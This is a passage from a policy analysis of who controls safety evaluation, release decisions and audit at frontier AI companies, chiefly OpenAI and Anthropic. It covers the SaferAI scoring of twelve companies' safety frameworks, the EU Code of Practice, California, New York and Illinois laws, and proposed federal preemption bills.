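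Vacant posts are normal for a month or two. If a post stays empty through a major release, the assessor should find out who did the job, because an acting head who hopes to keep the job has a strong reason to avoid trouble.

Rules that change around the time of a release are the clearest warning sign, but the assessor has to check whether they became looser or stricter. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. Small changes of wording can matter as much. xAI's final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind's third framework replaced the names of three review councils with "appropriate governance function".

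OpenAI also rewrote its rules close to a release, but its case is less suspicious. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) appeared two weeks before OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the critical threshold for cybersecurity. A company trying to escape its own rules would have been unlikely to make that declaration, and OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

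### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

| | Written rules | Observed practice | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: evaluation | The chief executive or a designated person appoints the SAG and provides resources | Evaluators report through the research organisation; OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October | Whether anyone outside management must approve changes to the framework |
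| Anthropic: evaluation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a Risk Report is adequate; at least 200 employees can read it in full | METR found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, and Anthropic later changed the threshold concerned | Who can remove the officer |
| OpenAI: release | The leadership decides, but the SSC can halt a release | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Who made that decision, and whether the SSC has ever halted a release |
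| Anthropic: release | The chief executive and the officer decide; the board and the trust must approve only when marginal risk is central | The chief executive announced a delay in November | What happens if the two executives disagree |
| OpenAI: audit | The company has agreed to form an internal checking team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | Four outside assessors examine models and safeguards, but not whether OpenAI follows its own policy | Who will be able to remove the head of the internal team |
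| Anthropic: audit | The same agreement; Anthropic also cannot veto the findings of METR's embedded team | Six METR employees work inside; in a separate review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | The same, and who at Anthropic can end METR's access |

Each chief executive could skew safety evaluation. Neither company has published a rule that requires an outsider's consent before management replaces the head of evaluation, cuts her budget or reassigns her. Each chief executive could also skew audit, because both companies choose their outside evaluators and neither has explained who will control the internal team.

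The release decision is harder to classify. OpenAI's chief executive cannot release a model publicly if the SSC objects, but the committee depends heavily on management for its evidence. OpenAI's leadership might be able to approve internal use alone, since SAG review is optional there. Anthropic's chief executive needs the officer's agreement for both public and internal releases, but this requirement is a weak check if he can replace the officer.

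Both companies therefore score two out of three for functions under one executive's control, or three if the unknowns turn out badly, but their weaknesses differ. OpenAI has the stronger check on public releases, backed by its agreement with two state attorneys general. Anthropic has the stronger outside scrutiny, since METR can publish findings about company practices. The trust, rather than management, also chooses a majority of Anthropic's board.

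OpenAI's written rules offer more protection than Anthropic's arrangement when a model seems dangerous just before launch, but Anthropic's is more likely to expose an undisclosed breach of policy. Neither gives much protection against a chief executive who wants employees to start using a dangerous model.

### Twelve companies' safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, made the most detailed comparison of what AI companies have written down. Their study, first published in December 2025, covers the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

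The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score was 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, depending on how fully the framework met the criterion. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". The criteria fell into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

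Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, with a median of 20% against a possible 75%. Other industries have long used boards, risk officers and auditors, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies may simply not have adopted methods that already exist.

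| Company | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Outside audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 15% |
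| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Eight of the 12 companies scored nothing for an executive risk officer, and seven scored nothing for internal audit. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver described a proper board risk committee. The high scores for G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, warrant some caution because the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

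### Why good documentation is not independence

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, and they warn that this cannot show whether the process works or whether the company follows it. The scores will therefore underrate a company that has strict practices but describes them vaguely, and overrate one that ignores its well-written framework.

The scores also give little information about who controls the overseers. G42 earned 90% for a risk committee made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. All four are managers, so the chief executive might be able to dismiss the whole committee. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its SAG, which also earned 90%. Anthropic earned 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes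 decisions or challenges the people who make them.

The comparison may leave out the documents that matter most. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes comes from the company's charter, so it did not affect Meta's score. The agreement that strengthened the SSC in October 2025 was also not part of OpenAI's framework.

One criterion did bear directly on independence, namely whether a company commits to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. All 12 companies scored 0%. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's embedded team, and OpenAI has promised not to ask Apollo for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. These are real improvements, but both companies made them in agreements with evaluators, so a new study based only on the frameworks could miss them.

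The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3 has since dropped the company's promise to pause on its own. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which could raise its 25% score on that measure. The White House Accord may have the largest effect on audit. Three of its six signatories, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, had scored nothing for internal audit, and all six have now agreed to create an internal checking team. Their scores would probably rise even if each company's chief executive appointed the whole team.

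### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring separate functions. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts: overseeing how the company manages them, managing them, monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A company can satisfy this part of the Code by assigning oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. An internal audit function, or an equivalent, supports the assurance.

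Neither OpenAI's vice president of research and safety nor Jared Kaplan, who is both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer at Anthropic, would fit that description of the monitoring executive. Both companies may still comply with the Code, because it allows other arrangements and someone else may hold the monitoring role.

Kodama and Chen explain that the Code also expects companies to keep their risk staff independent, give them adequate resources and reward them for estimating risk correctly. Companies must engage qualified outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed up to these safety rules. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models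 since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies. Its full set of duties applies to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which helps an assessor look for suspicious changes.

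A company that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law also gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but requires a more detailed framework. It also gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 goes further on audits, requiring one every year from 2028. The value of those audits will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor is allowed to examine decisions as well as documents.

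The Code and the California law do not settle who may appoint or remove an overseer, and New York's additions and a yearly audit would not settle it either. Whistleblower protections limit the reasons for which a company may punish someone, but management keeps the power to dismiss that person.

A company could use SB 53 to fill the gap. If it wrote into its published framework that the chief executive cannot remove the head of evaluation without the independent directors' consent, that promise would become legally binding. The company could still delete the promise, but it would have to publish the change and give its reasons.

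### Federal bills that would displace state law

Congress could override much of this state law, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these executive measures is a statute.

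The main bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft they released in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

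In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three main areas the state laws cover: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If a three-year freeze began in 2027 and covered Illinois' audits, it would suspend them in 2028 and 2029. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules cost small firms the most.

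On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audits for companies whose AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trahan's version has better prospects in the new Congress because Democrats won both chambers in November, but she will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

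Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says it would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. Only one federal court, in Washington, could hear the request, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin objects that the draft creates a single point of failure, and suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the court too, though he understands why Anthropic, which has fought with the Trump administration, would not want to give federal officials wide discretion. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

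OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because it is based on the states' general power to supervise charities and the bill exempts laws that apply to everyone. Anthropic's board majority doesn't depend on state AI laws either, because it comes from the company's charter. A federal law could, however, remove the legal force that SB 53 gives to a company's published safety framework, including any promise in it to protect an overseer from dismissal.
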